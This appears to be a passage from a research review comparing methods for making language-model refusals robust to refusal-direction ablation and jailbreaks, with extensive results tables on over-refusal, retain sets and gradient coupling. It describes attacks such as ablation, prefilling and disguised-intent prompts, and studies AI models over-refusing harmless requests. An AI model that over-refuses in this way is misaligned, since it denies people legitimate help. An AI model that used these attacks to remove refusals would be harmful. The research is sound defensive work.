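On XSTest, Mistral's compliance fell from 92.4% to 88.4% under both plain refusal training and ReFAT. Since the two differ only in ablation, which simulates an attack, the added over-refusal seems to come from fine-tuning on refusals rather than from the simulated attack. CAT and R2D2 lowered compliance further, to 83.6% and 80.0%. Their attacks could be responsible, but so could their away loss, which ReFAT lacks.

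This evidence is weak. The test has only 100 prompts, so a 4-point difference is about four answers, which could easily be due to chance. The prompts also come from the same small collection as 150 of the training examples, which probably makes all the models trained on this data score better than they would on other borderline prompts.

Models trained with ReFAT very rarely refused ordinary questions. Out of 5,700 MMLU questions, Llama-3 refused none, Mistral refused 2 and Gemma refused 6, or at most 0.1%. But Mistral trained with R2D2 also refused only 10, even though it failed to answer a fifth of the XSTest prompts. Exam questions are too clearly harmless to reveal this kind of over-refusal.

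Yu and colleagues credit the harmless data with keeping the loss of capability negligible, but they don't test this with a run that leaves the data out. Plain refusal training keeps the benign loss, R2D2 and CAT use the same harmless examples, and the released LAT model was trained with its own benign loss on UltraChat. Their closest evidence is a remark that slight changes to the settings of CAT and R2D2, such as the weight of the benign loss, often made performance much worse.

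### More over-refusal in a retest

In a newer experiment, ablation did cause over-refusal. In *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026) reimplemented ReFAT on Llama-3.2-1B, using 566 harmful and 566 harmless prompts with the original model's own answers. The original model refused 7.8% of 500 other harmless prompts. After three passes through the data, the rate was 6.2% with ordinary fine-tuning and 21.2% with ReFAT. After a single pass of ReFAT, the length Yu and colleagues recommend, it was 23.8%.

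Several differences could explain the conflict with the Mistral result. The model is much smaller, the training updates all its weights instead of using LoRA, and the retain set has no XSTest prompts.

Merchan and colleagues then tested whether a KL penalty would help. They trained four versions on 256 prompts of each kind for eight updates, with the following results.

| Training | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) | MMLU (%) |
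|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 100 | 15.6 | 45.9 |
| With KL penalty | 98.0 | 18.2 | 46.3 |
| With ablation | 100 | 27.2 | 45.4 |
| With both | 97.0 | 1.6 | 42.2 |

With ablation, the penalty cut refusals of harmless prompts from 27.2% to 1.6%. It has a weight of 100 and applies only at the end of the prompt, where the model chooses the first token of its answer, so it acts mainly on the choice between answering and refusing. An average over a long answer barely measures that choice.

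The combination also damaged the model. MMLU fell by 3.7 points from the original 45.9%. GSM8K fell from 32.6% to 16.2% when the answer had to follow a set format, but only from 43.8% to 41.2% when any final number counted. The model could still do most of the mathematics but often failed to follow the format, perhaps because the penalty protects only the first token. These results come from single short runs, and the penalty didn't reduce over-refusal without ablation, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

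### DeepRefusal

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, developed a related method called DeepRefusal. It computes one refusal direction before training and keeps it fixed. During training, it ablates the direction at random:

$$h_t^{(l)\prime} = h_t^{(l)} - Q_l\, M_{l,t}\, \hat v\,\hat v^{\top} h_t^{(l)}$$

$Q_l$ is 1 with probability $p$ for each layer, and $M_{l,t}$ is 1 with probability $p$ for each token at that layer; otherwise they are 0. At the chosen $p = 0.5$, training removes the direction from a given hidden state a quarter of the time. Some training examples also begin the reply with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model learns to switch to a refusal.

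Unlike ReFAT, DeepRefusal also applies the ablation to harmless examples, so, as in Chen and colleagues' target-free training, the attack itself doesn't signal harm.

The data consist of 2,000 harmful examples, plus 4,000 examples from UltraChat and 500 from XSTest and OR-Bench. The benign loss is cross-entropy on fixed written answers. The table shows capability before and after DeepRefusal, with plain refusal training on the same data for comparison.

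| Model | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | MT-Bench | MT-Bench after refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63.8 → 63.6 | 75.4 → 72.4 | 6.89 → 5.94 | 6.27 |
| Llama-2-7B | 46.4 → 46.8 | 23.0 → 21.8 | 5.09 → 4.71 | 4.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.0 → 58.1 | 41.7 → 41.0 | 6.55 → 5.65 | 5.33 |
| Gemma-7B | 50.2 → 50.9 | 27.9 → 32.5 | 5.40 → 4.63 | 4.47 |

Xie and colleagues describe the loss as minimal. That fits the MMLU results, but MT-Bench scores fell by 7 to 14%. Most of this drop also occurred without ablation, and Mistral and Gemma scored even lower after plain refusal training. Fine-tuning on the written answers and refusals therefore seems to account for most of the lost quality.

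The paper also reports that circuit breakers cut Llama-3's GSM8K score from 75.4% to 42.8%, and interprets the drop as a sign that the method disrupts the model's language. The 42.8% is probably a copying error, because the MMLU and GSM8K scores given for Llama-3 with circuit breakers match those for Mistral to two decimal places, and Zou and colleagues found almost no change in Llama-3's GSM8K score.

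Over-refusal did depend on the ablation. When Xie and colleagues raised $p$ on Llama-3, the share of 200 borderline prompts that the model refused rose from 20.0% at $p = 0$ to 28.5% at $p = 0.5$ and 49.5% at $p = 1$. This agrees with Merchan and colleagues' result but not with the result for Mistral.

A model that cannot use its main cue for refusing has to learn others, and some of those probably also occur in harmless prompts. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to such harmless cues in the harmful training prompts.

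### Fail-closed alignment

ReFAT and DeepRefusal train a model to refuse without one direction at a time. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong extend this to many directions, so that a model can lose several and still refuse. Their method repeats three steps up to ten times:

1. It searches for a direction that controls refusal in the current model.
2. It ablates this direction and all the earlier ones on harmful prompts, at every layer and token.
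3. It trains the model to refuse those prompts anyway, while a KL penalty on harmless prompts keeps it close to the original model.

The ablation in the second step is $h' = h - Q_k Q_k^{\top} h$, where the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the $k$ directions found so far. In Llama-3-8B, ablating all ten directions after training raised the success rate of harmful requests only from 0% to 1%. When training had ablated only the newest direction each time, the rate rose to 97%.

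Coalson and Hong find each direction by gradient descent. When they instead used the difference between average hidden states on Gemma2-2B, accuracy on general tests fell by 5.1 points, possibly because that direction overlaps with concepts the model also uses for harmless prompts.

The retain set has 4,500 prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and 200 from XSTest. The original model writes both the refusals and the helpful answers, and a keyword filter removes any response of the wrong kind. As an exception, Llama-2-7B uses cross-entropy as its benign loss instead of a KL penalty, because it refused 28% of XSTest prompts before training and a KL penalty would have preserved that tendency. Its XSTest answers come from Llama-3-8B.

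The table compares the results with DeepRefusal, which Coalson and Hong also tested. They left out ReFAT because it has no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its results.

| Model | XSTest compliance, original (%) | DeepRefusal (%) | Fail-closed (%) | MT-Bench, original | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 72 | 60 | 46 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 70 | 92 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
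| Gemma2-2B | 98 | 34 | 88 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 6.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 100 | 62 | 76 | 6.8 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 94 | 72 | 96 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 94 | 38 | 100 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

Fail-closed training preserved answer quality better on every model and compliance better on all but Llama-2. The compliance figures come from only 50 XSTest prompts, but most of the gaps between the methods are too large to be due to chance. Average accuracy on six general tests fell by at most 0.9 points. Average attack success was below 5% for every model.

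LoRA may explain some of the difference between models. Coalson and Hong trained Qwen and Granite with LoRA, and neither lost any compliance. They updated all the weights of the other four models. When they repeated the training of Gemma2-9B with LoRA, its average compliance on XSTest and Alpaca rose from 86.1% to 94.4%.

Training Gemma2-2B on the original model's own answers gave 5.6% higher compliance and 46.8% lower attack success than training on fixed answers from other sources. This doesn't show that the helpful answers caused the improvement, because the refusals changed too. With a KL penalty, the model learns to copy the refusals but not the helpful answers.

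Coalson and Hong also trained Gemma2-2B without the benign loss, a test missing from the ReFAT paper. The model complied with only 40.8% of harmless prompts from XSTest and Alpaca, compared with 94.5% at the highest benign-loss weight they tried. Removing the loss barely changed average accuracy on the general tests, which was 60.0% without it and 60.5% at that weight. Attack success was 0.1% without the loss and 1.8% at that weight. The benign loss therefore kept the model answering harmless prompts but made little difference to its knowledge. Its effect on the quality of longer answers is unknown because the paper reports no MT-Bench score for this run.

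## How refusal spreads to harmless requests that look risky

A model uses the same parameters to answer harmless requests and to refuse harmful ones, so any update on a harmful prompt can also change its responses to other prompts. For small updates, a short calculation gives the size of this side effect.

### The effect of one update

Suppose training takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to make the refusal $r$ more probable on a harmful prompt $x$. The parameters change by $\Delta\theta = \eta\,\nabla_\theta \ln f_\theta(r \mid x)$. When a step is small, the change in any smooth function of the parameters is roughly the dot product of its gradient and $\Delta\theta$. For the probability of the same refusal on a harmless prompt $u$, this gives

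$$\Delta \ln f_\theta(r \mid u) \;\approx\; \eta\, g_u \cdot g_x \;=\; \eta\,\|g_u\|\,\|g_x\| \cos\varphi, \qquad g_u = \nabla_\theta \ln f_\theta(r \mid u), \quad g_x = \nabla_\theta \ln f_\theta(r \mid x)$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, training the model to refuse $x$ also makes it more likely to refuse $u$. If they are at right angles, the step has almost no effect on $u$.

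*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used this approximation to find which training examples had influenced a prediction. On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978. The approximation may be less accurate for language models, because they are far larger and are usually trained with optimisers such as Adam, for which the formula needs adjusting.

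The effects of several examples in one update add up. If the update also includes a benign loss with weight $\lambda$ on an answer $y$ to an ordinary prompt $v$, the total is

$$\Delta \ln f_\theta(r \mid u) \;\approx\; \eta\,\big[\,g_u \cdot g_x \;+\; \lambda\, g_u \cdot \nabla_\theta \ln f_\theta(y \mid v)\,\big]$$

The second term is negative if learning to answer $v$ makes the model less likely to refuse $u$. A harmless example therefore protects $u$ only if its gradient overlaps with $u$'s. Gradient projection, which removes the conflicting part of a gradient before the update, uses the same quantities.

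The overlap depends partly on hidden states. Take a layer that multiplies a hidden state $h$ by a weight matrix. The gradient for that matrix is $\delta h^\top$, where $\delta$ is the gradient at the layer's output. For a single token position in each prompt, the overlap is then exactly

$$(\delta_u \cdot \delta_x)\,(h_u \cdot h_x)$$

Training this matrix on one prompt has no first-order effect on the other if the two hidden states are at right angles. If the hidden states are similar, refusal spreads when the same change in the layer's output would make the model more likely to refuse both prompts.

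### An illustration with two features

As an illustration, describe each prompt by two numbers from 0 to 1: the sensitivity of its wording, $s$, and its visible harmful intent, $h$. Let the model's refusal score be

$$z = b + w_1 s + w_2 h$$

and its probability of refusing $1/(1+e^{-z})$. A score of −2 then means a 12% chance of refusal, 0 means 50% and +2 means 88%.

Ordinary chat has neither feature and must score −2, so $b = -2$. Openly harmful requests have both features in full and must score +2, so $w_1 + w_2 = 4$. Many pairs of weights satisfy this, and the smallest is $w_1 = w_2 = 2$. Gradient descent from zero also reaches this pair. The gradient of the score with respect to $(b, w_1, w_2)$ is $(1, s, h)$, which is $(1, 1, 1)$ for a harmful request, so each harmful example changes both weights equally.

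A borderline prompt, such as the earlier question about killing a Linux process, has $s = 1$ and $h = 0$. Its score is $-2 + 2 + 0 = 0$, so the model refuses it half the time. Its gradient is $(1, 1, 0)$, whose dot product with the harmful request's gradient, $(1, 1, 1)$, is 2. The harmful gradient's dot product with itself is 3, so every update on a harmful request raises the borderline prompt's score two-thirds as much as it raises the harmful request's score.

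Training on more ordinary chat can't correct this. Its gradient is $(1, 0, 0)$, so it changes only $b$, not $w_1$. Lowering $b$ would reduce refusals of borderline prompts, but it would lower the score of harmful requests by the same amount.

Requiring a score of −2 on borderline prompts does correct it. The weights become $w_1 = 0$ and $w_2 = 4$, so the model scores requests by intent alone. However, it then misses a harmful request disguised so that only a quarter of its intent is visible. The original weights give this request a score of $-2 + 2 + 0.5 = 0.5$, while the intent-only weights give it $-2 + 0 + 1 = -1$. The table also shows an attack that replaces the sensitive wording but leaves the intent clear.

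| Weights | Borderline prompt refused (%) | Harmful request with hidden intent refused (%) | Harmful request with innocent wording refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1 = 2,\; w_2 = 2$ | 50 | 62 | 50 |
| $w_1 = 0,\; w_2 = 4$ | 12 | 27 | 88 |

Sensitive wording is an unreliable sign of harm, but it still helps a model detect harmful requests when an attacker has hidden the intent. The model that relies only on intent is safer when the attacker changes the wording instead.

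Robust refusal training would add the request with hidden intent to the training data. If that request must also score at least +2, $w_2$ has to rise to 16. A harmless prompt with sensitive wording and slight apparent intent, say 0.1, then scores −0.4, and the model refuses it 40% of the time. Training on requests with hidden intent can therefore bring back over-refusal that the borderline examples had removed.

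Real models show a similar pattern. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* used GPT-4o to make harmful training prompts harmless while keeping as much of their content as possible. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. An uncensored Llama-3-8B refused 3.6% of these rewritten prompts before safety training and all of them after training on harmful prompts alone, though it may have been refusing nearly everything by then. When training included a benign loss weighted four times as heavily as the refusal loss, the model refused 71% of the rewritten prompts and 45% of looser rewrites that kept less of the original content, so refusals depended on similarity to the harmful training data.

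### Gradient overlap during safety training

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, measured gradient overlap in language models as they learned to refuse. They used a formula from Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, which splits the effect of one update into three factors:

$$\Delta \ln \pi(\cdot \mid u) \;\approx\; -\eta\; A(u)\; K(u, x)\; G(x, r)$$

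Here $\pi$ gives the probabilities of the first token of the response. The factors do the following:

- $G$ is the gap between the model's current probabilities on $x$ and the token it is learning. It shrinks to zero once the model has learned the example.
- $K$ contains the dot products between the gradients of the logits on the two prompts, so it measures how strongly they are coupled.
- $A$ converts the resulting changes in logits into changes in log-probability.

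In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), Ren shows the effect with handwritten digits. One update on an image of a 4 makes the network more likely to label a 9 as a 4, but barely changes its prediction for a 0.

Training under attack could worsen over-refusal by keeping the gap $G$ large. In plain refusal training, a harmful example has little effect once the model refuses it. If an attacker keeps finding prompts that the model answers, $G$ stays large, so the updates and their side effects on similar prompts continue. Lu, Xu and colleagues trained without attacks, so their experiments don't test this.

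Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals made all three models much safer, but each then refused more than 20% of borderline prompts. Refusal rates on harmful and borderline prompts rose together during training.

To measure the coupling, the researchers took 25 harmful and 25 borderline prompts from XSTest and 25 ordinary prompts from Alpaca. Computing $K$ in full would take too much memory, so they estimated it for the most probable tokens and a subset of the parameters. They then took the estimate's Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and divided it by the same norm for a prompt paired with itself.

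The coupling between harmful and borderline prompts was high and stayed fairly stable throughout training. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) also reports that the directional structure of these gradient similarities remains stable during fine-tuning. If so, ordinary safety training does little to separate the two kinds of prompt, and refusal keeps spreading from harmful prompts to borderline ones.

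But a norm has no sign, so a high value shows that two prompts influence each other, not whether refusal rises or falls. The evidence for the direction comes from the refusal rates. Borderline prompts were also more strongly coupled to ordinary prompts than ordinary prompts were to each other. Ordinary chat may therefore influence borderline prompts considerably, but that influence does not necessarily help the model tell them apart from harmful ones, as with $b$ in the illustration.

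The researchers also tracked the total probability of a list of standard refusals. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this total reached about 10% early in training, even for a request to describe a hurricane. The figure is approximate because the list includes overlapping phrases and openings such as "No," that can begin a normal answer. On the two larger models, the total for this prompt changed little.

### Separating the prompts before safety training

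X-Boundary separates hidden states during safety training. Lu, Xu and colleagues instead add a short stage called DCR (discernment via contrastive refinement) before safety training. DCR uses 250 borderline prompts from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts that don't appear in the safety training.

The stage applies a contrastive loss to the hidden states at a middle layer, 13 for Qwen and 15 for Llama. If a harmful prompt and a borderline prompt have a cosine similarity above 0.25, the loss pushes them apart. If two prompts of the same kind have a similarity below 0.75, it pulls them together. The further a pair is from its threshold, the harder the loss pushes or pulls. The later layers stay frozen, and the whole stage takes less than a minute. A language-modelling loss with a weight of 0.001 helps preserve general ability.

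DCR substantially reduced the coupling between harmful and borderline prompts and changed the other pairs only slightly. The borderline prompts measured came from the contrastive training set, so the reduction could be smaller on new prompts. The paper also gives a proof that separating hidden states reduces the coupling, but one step reverses an inequality, so the measured drop is better evidence.

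The table compares DCR with plain safety training and with a version that adds the 250 XSTest prompts to the fine-tuning data. The win rate is measured against the model given plain safety training, so 50% means equal quality.

| Model | Training | XSTest compliance (%) | Compliance on four other borderline sets (%) | Safe responses to harmful prompts (%) | MMLU (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
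| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Plain | 73 | 78 | 72 | 59 | 50.0 |
| | + XSTest | 75 | 78 | 77 | 59 | 50.1 |
| | DCR | 98 | 88 | 81 | 58 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Plain | 66 | 72 | 95 | 71 | 50.0 |
| | + XSTest | 74 | 78 | 95 | 72 | 49.9 |
| | DCR | 93 | 88 | 94 | 70 | 45.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | Plain | 79 | 82 | 93 | 61 | 50.0 |
| | + XSTest | 84 | 82 | 91 | 60 | 49.7 |
| | DCR | 93 | 92 | 91 | 59 | 46.0 |

DCR raised compliance on the four other sets by 10 to 16 points, so the separation generalised beyond its training prompts. Adding the same XSTest prompts to fine-tuning helped much less, and the models still refused 16 to 26% of them. One reason may be that these prompts made up only about 1% of the data. Another may be that cross-entropy gives little weight to the choice between answering and refusing.

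The separation made the two larger models' answers slightly worse than plain safety training did, and Llama-3's score on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, fell from 45% to 39%. Longer contrastive training made answers worse still. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, increasing training from three passes through the data to five cut the win rate from 51.8% to 44.3%.

Lu, Xu and colleagues tested safety on 938 harmful prompts but ran no attacks such as GCG or PAIR, so their tests don't measure the drawback in the illustration. A model that has learned to give less weight to sensitive wording might do well on openly harmful prompts and still be easier to fool with disguised ones.

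### Hidden states on over-refused prompts

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, looked for the overlap in the hidden states of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used 100 ordinary prompts from Alpaca, 100 malicious ones from WildJailbreak and 100 over-refused ones from OR-Bench.

The researchers trained simple classifiers, known as probes, at each layer to tell ordinary prompts from malicious ones by the hidden state of the last token. The probes did this accurately, but when the researchers then applied them to the over-refused prompts, the probes classified most of them as malicious. A repeat with 1,000 prompts of each kind gave the same result.

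Decoding Llama-3's hidden states at each layer into their most likely tokens produced words such as "sure" and "glad" for ordinary prompts, "sorry" and "unfortunately" for malicious prompts, and a mixture for harmless prompts that the model refused.

The probe results don't establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the models can't effectively tell over-refused prompts from malicious ones, because the probes' training data had the same gap as the data in the illustration. Ordinary prompts lacked both sensitive wording and harmful intent, while malicious prompts probably had both. A probe could therefore rely on wording even if the hidden states also contained a clear sign of intent.

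Lu, Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by sorting the hidden states of XSTest prompts into two clusters without using labels. The clusters matched the safe and unsafe labels less than 76% of the time at every layer. This suggests that intent is not the most prominent difference between these prompts, though a probe trained on both safe and unsafe prompts might still detect it.

Zhang and colleagues also found that malicious prompts had a higher cosine similarity to over-refused prompts than to ordinary ones. They inferred that the gradients of malicious and over-refused prompts point in similar directions, but did not measure them. Similar hidden states make gradient overlap more likely, but they determine only one of the two factors in the product above.

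One remedy modifies the circuit-breaker losses to give less weight to harmful examples whose hidden states resemble the average for over-refused prompts. On Llama-3, this cut refusals on OR-Bench's hard set from 74.7% to 54.6%, but it isn't clear how much of the drop came from giving those examples less weight. The method divides the similarities by a temperature, set to 2 in that run, so two examples whose similarities differ by 0.2 receive weights that differ by only about 10%. A temperature of 4 makes the weights only slightly more equal, yet the refusal rate at that setting was 70.4%.

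*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found less overlap between over-refusal and the refusal of harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper tested the model on harmless tasks with sensitive content, such as translating a dangerous-sounding question or analysing its sentiment. The prompts it wrongly refused had hidden states close to those of prompts it answered for the same task, and did not cluster with harmful requests. The over-refusal direction, measured as the average direction from answered to over-refused prompts, varied by task and had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction at layer 17.

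Ablating the harmful-refusal direction also reduced justified refusals more than mistaken ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reported that over-refusal almost disappeared, which is hard to reconcile with this result, although the prompts differed.

### What the linear example leaves out

The model in the illustration has a single feature for sensitive wording, so one kind of borderline example is enough to correct its over-refusal. If over-refusal varies by task, as Maskey and colleagues found, training on examples about killing computer processes may do little to stop a model from refusing to translate a threatening message.

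Its features are also fixed, and training changes only their weights. A real model can learn new features, which is how DCR can reduce over-refusal without a visible loss of safety on its tests. It could also combine features in ways that a sum can't, such as treating "kill" as a warning sign only when the target is a person.

The score also doesn't reflect how the training refusals are worded. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the refusals used in safety training into a statement of refusal and an explanation of the reasons. The statement contributes significantly to false refusals, and formulaic openings can make a model more sensitive to superficial cues even without an explicit refusal. Two developers who train on the same prompts could therefore get different rates of over-refusal because they worded the refusals differently.

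## Which examples to put in the retain set

Most retain sets use some combination of generic conversations, borderline prompts and correct refusals of harmful requests. Refusal spreads most easily to harmless prompts that resemble the harmful training data, so including such prompts in the retain set should protect a model best.

Few experiments compare retain sets in robust refusal training. Most controlled comparisons come from ordinary safety fine-tuning, which pairs a fixed set of harmful prompts with refusals and includes no defence against new attacks. Robust refusal training can keep pushing a model towards refusal for longer, so a retain set that works in ordinary fine-tuning may preserve less of the model's usefulness in robust training.

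### Generic conversations

Generic conversations in the retain set mostly preserve a model's willingness to answer similar requests. Zou and colleagues trained models with circuit breakers, a form of robust refusal training, using a retain set of UltraChat and XSTest, plus refusals for Llama-3. They tested the models on 500 harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Llama-3's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2% and Mistral's from 2.0% to 3.4%, while the R2D2 model refused 10.6% of the requests.

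The models did much worse on safe prompts that look harmful. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, published days after the models' release, found that refusals on OR-Bench rose from 4% to 38.5%. XSTest contains only 250 safe prompts, and including them in the retain set evidently did not protect borderline prompts in general.

Generic examples can also weaken safety. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B only on plain harmless prompts paired with the model's own answers. Its compliance with openly harmful requests rose from 1.1% to 6.8%, and its refusal rate on harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak rose from 22.4% to 32.4%. On the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, compliance with openly harmful requests also rose, but jailbreaks succeeded less often.

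Some harmless examples damage safety more than others. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 1,000 harmless examples and varied how many came from a set it had identified as harmful to safety. A content check had flagged none of them. Small shares had small or unstable effects, but larger shares made harmful requests succeed more often, and adding ordinary examples only partly reversed this. In robust refusal training, the refusal loss would probably counteract some of the damage, but a badly chosen retain set could still work against that loss.

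### Refusals of harmful requests

Many refusal losses include a toward loss, which trains the model to refuse, but circuit breakers don't. Their rerouting loss pushes the hidden states on harmful text away from the original ones regardless of what the model was about to write, which is a problem if it was about to refuse.

In the earlier example, moving a hidden state from (3, 4) to (4, −3) brings the rerouting loss to zero. If the later layers turn (3, 4) into a polite refusal, the move may destroy a correct refusal.

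To preserve Llama-3's existing refusals, Zou and colleagues leave the user requests out of its harmful training text and add refusals to its retain set, where the benign loss penalises changes to the model's representations.

They tested the effect of the retained refusals by leaving them out:

| Llama-3 retain set | Average success of six attacks (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Without refusals | 0.6 | 7.7 |
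| With refusals | 2.5 | 8.0 |

The original model scored 8.05 on MT-Bench, so circuit breakers lowered the score by 0.35 points without refusals in the retain set and by 0.05 with them. Attack success was lower without the refusals because nothing then held the hidden states on harmful requests in place. Training could disrupt all of those states, and an attack that produces nonsense counts as a failure.

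The lower MT-Bench score is harder to explain, because MT-Bench tests ordinary conversation, where a model rarely needs to refuse. Perhaps the disruption spread from harmful requests to ordinary ones, and the retained refusals limited that spread. The comparison covers only one model, and the gap of 0.3 is modest. Zou and colleagues did not try retaining refusals on Mistral, because it had no refusal training to preserve.

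Adding more refusal examples to cross-entropy training can cause over-refusal. The evidence comes from ordinary fine-tuning on tasks such as school mathematics, where developers add refusals to keep the model safe. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety data for Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Larger shares generally made the models safer but increased refusals on XSTest. With one safety dataset, a few examples greatly reduced harmful answers, but adding more sometimes increased them again. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) also found that adding safety examples kept increasing over-refusal, with diminishing gains in safety.

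A hidden-state distance or a KL penalty should carry less of this risk than cross-entropy, because both keep the original model's refusals about as likely as they were, while cross-entropy continues to make them more likely.

### Harmless versions of the harmful prompts

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* tests whether the most useful harmless examples are the harmful prompts with the harm taken out. One of its examples is a request for help creating a fake testimonial video. Creating a video is harmless, and so is asking for help, but safety training links both to refusal along with the fraud. The paper calls such harmless cues refusal triggers and extracts them in three steps:

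1. GPT-4o lists the harmless events in a harmful training prompt.
2. It rewrites the prompt to keep those events, changing only what is needed to remove the harm.
3. The researchers give the rewritten prompt back to GPT-4o and check that it answers. If it refuses, they repeat the extraction with a different random seed.

They used 248 examples made in this way as a retain set and compared them with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca. They tested three versions of ordinary safety fine-tuning. Plain fine-tuning uses cross-entropy on refusals and helpful answers. Prefilled fine-tuning puts a few words of agreement before each refusal, so the model learns to refuse even after it has begun to comply. Reinforcement learning rewards the model using a rule that checks whether its response is harmful, with a KL penalty.

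The first five columns of figures in the table give the share of harmless prompts that each model refused. Koala contains everyday requests, JailbreakBench's harmless prompts mirror its harmful ones, and the SQL prompts ask for database queries. The last column gives average compliance across three sets of harmful requests. For Llama-2, these requests came with a prefilling attack.

| Model | Training and retain set | Koala (%) | JailbreakBench (%) | OR-Bench hard (%) | GSM8K (%) | SQL (%) | Harmful requests answered (%) |
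|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, uncensored | Before training | 5.0 | 10 | 16.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 83.4 |
| | Plain, Alpaca | 57.2 | 96 | 99.9 | 95.8 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| | Plain, matched | 21.1 | 56 | 59.2 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| | Reinforcement, Alpaca | 6.7 | 67 | 98.5 | 0 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| | Reinforcement, matched | 4.4 | 18 | 57.1 | 0 | 1.3 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncensored | Before training | 3.3 | 6 | 10.4 | 0 | 0 | 85.5 |
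| | Plain, Alpaca | 43.3 | 90 | 99.6 | 30.4 | 74.1 | 0.3 |
| | Plain, matched | 15.0 | 75 | 51.6 | 0 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | Before training | 7.8 | 56 | 4.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 48.7 |
| | Prefilled, Alpaca | 33.3 | 92 | 99.9 | 51.2 | 10.2 | 7.2 |
| | Prefilled, matched | 12.2 | 39 | 55.3 | 1.0 | 3.4 | 12.0 |

The 248 matched examples led to fewer refusals than Alpaca in every comparison except one tie. They also led to more compliance with harmful requests, most of all with reinforcement learning, where compliance was 13.3%, compared with 2.8% for Alpaca.

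Over-refusal remained severe, with every model trained on matched examples still refusing more than half of OR-Bench's hard prompts. In the paper's figures, refusals fell below the original level only twice, for Llama-2 on JailbreakBench and for Llama-3 with reinforcement learning on Koala. Neither case was in plain fine-tuning, where the paper says its method achieved such a drop.

The Alpaca runs also look unusually bad. Llama-3 refused 96% of school mathematics problems after plain fine-tuning with Alpaca, a large set of harmless instructions. Lu, Xu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with Alpaca, and their model still answered 79% of the safe prompts in XSTest. The two groups used different tests and perhaps different settings, but a well-tuned generic retain set would probably narrow the gap.

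### Harmless prompts in the style of jailbreaks

A model trained on disguised harmful requests may learn to refuse harmless requests that use the same disguise. Gupta and colleagues measured this with WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful and harmless prompts that use role-play and similar framings. The harmful prompts stay fixed during training, so this is also ordinary safety fine-tuning, though it is closer to robust refusal training than the trigger experiments are.

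The researchers sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 harmful prompts and used a vote of three classifiers to label each answer harmful or safe. They kept the prompts that had produced both kinds of answer, 2,388 for Llama-3-8B, and used one of the model's safe answers to each prompt as the training target. One run trained on the half of these prompts that had most often produced harmful answers, and another on a random half.

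They then repeated both runs with a harmless jailbreak-style prompt after every harmful one. The harmful prompts and their order stayed the same, so any difference comes from the added examples and the longer training they require.

| Model | Training | Jailbreak success (%) | Jailbreak-style harmless refused (%) | Plain harmless refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Before training | 11.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 |
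| | Hardest half | 2.1 | 83.8 | 32.0 |
| | Hardest half + harmless | 5.1 | 49.0 | 14.3 |
| | Random half | 3.1 | 78.6 | 35.7 |
| | Random half + harmless | 7.9 | 30.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Before training | 20.1 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| | Hardest half | 1.1 | 90.0 | 55.1 |
| | Hardest half + harmless | 3.4 | 66.2 | 19.0 |
| | Random half | 0.9 | 91.4 | 43.5 |
| | Random half + harmless | 6.8 | 52.4 | 13.7 |

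The harmless examples cut refusals of harmless jailbreak-style prompts by 24 to 49 points but raised the success rate of real jailbreaks by 2 to 6 points. They also more than halved refusals of plain harmless prompts, even though the retain set contained no plain prompts. A model that has learned to answer harmless requests that look suspicious may also be more willing to answer ordinary ones.

The jailbreak-style test prompts in the table come from the same dataset as the training prompts. On prompts from another dataset, WildGuardMix, the reductions were somewhat smaller, at 22 to 38 points, so most of the benefit carried over.

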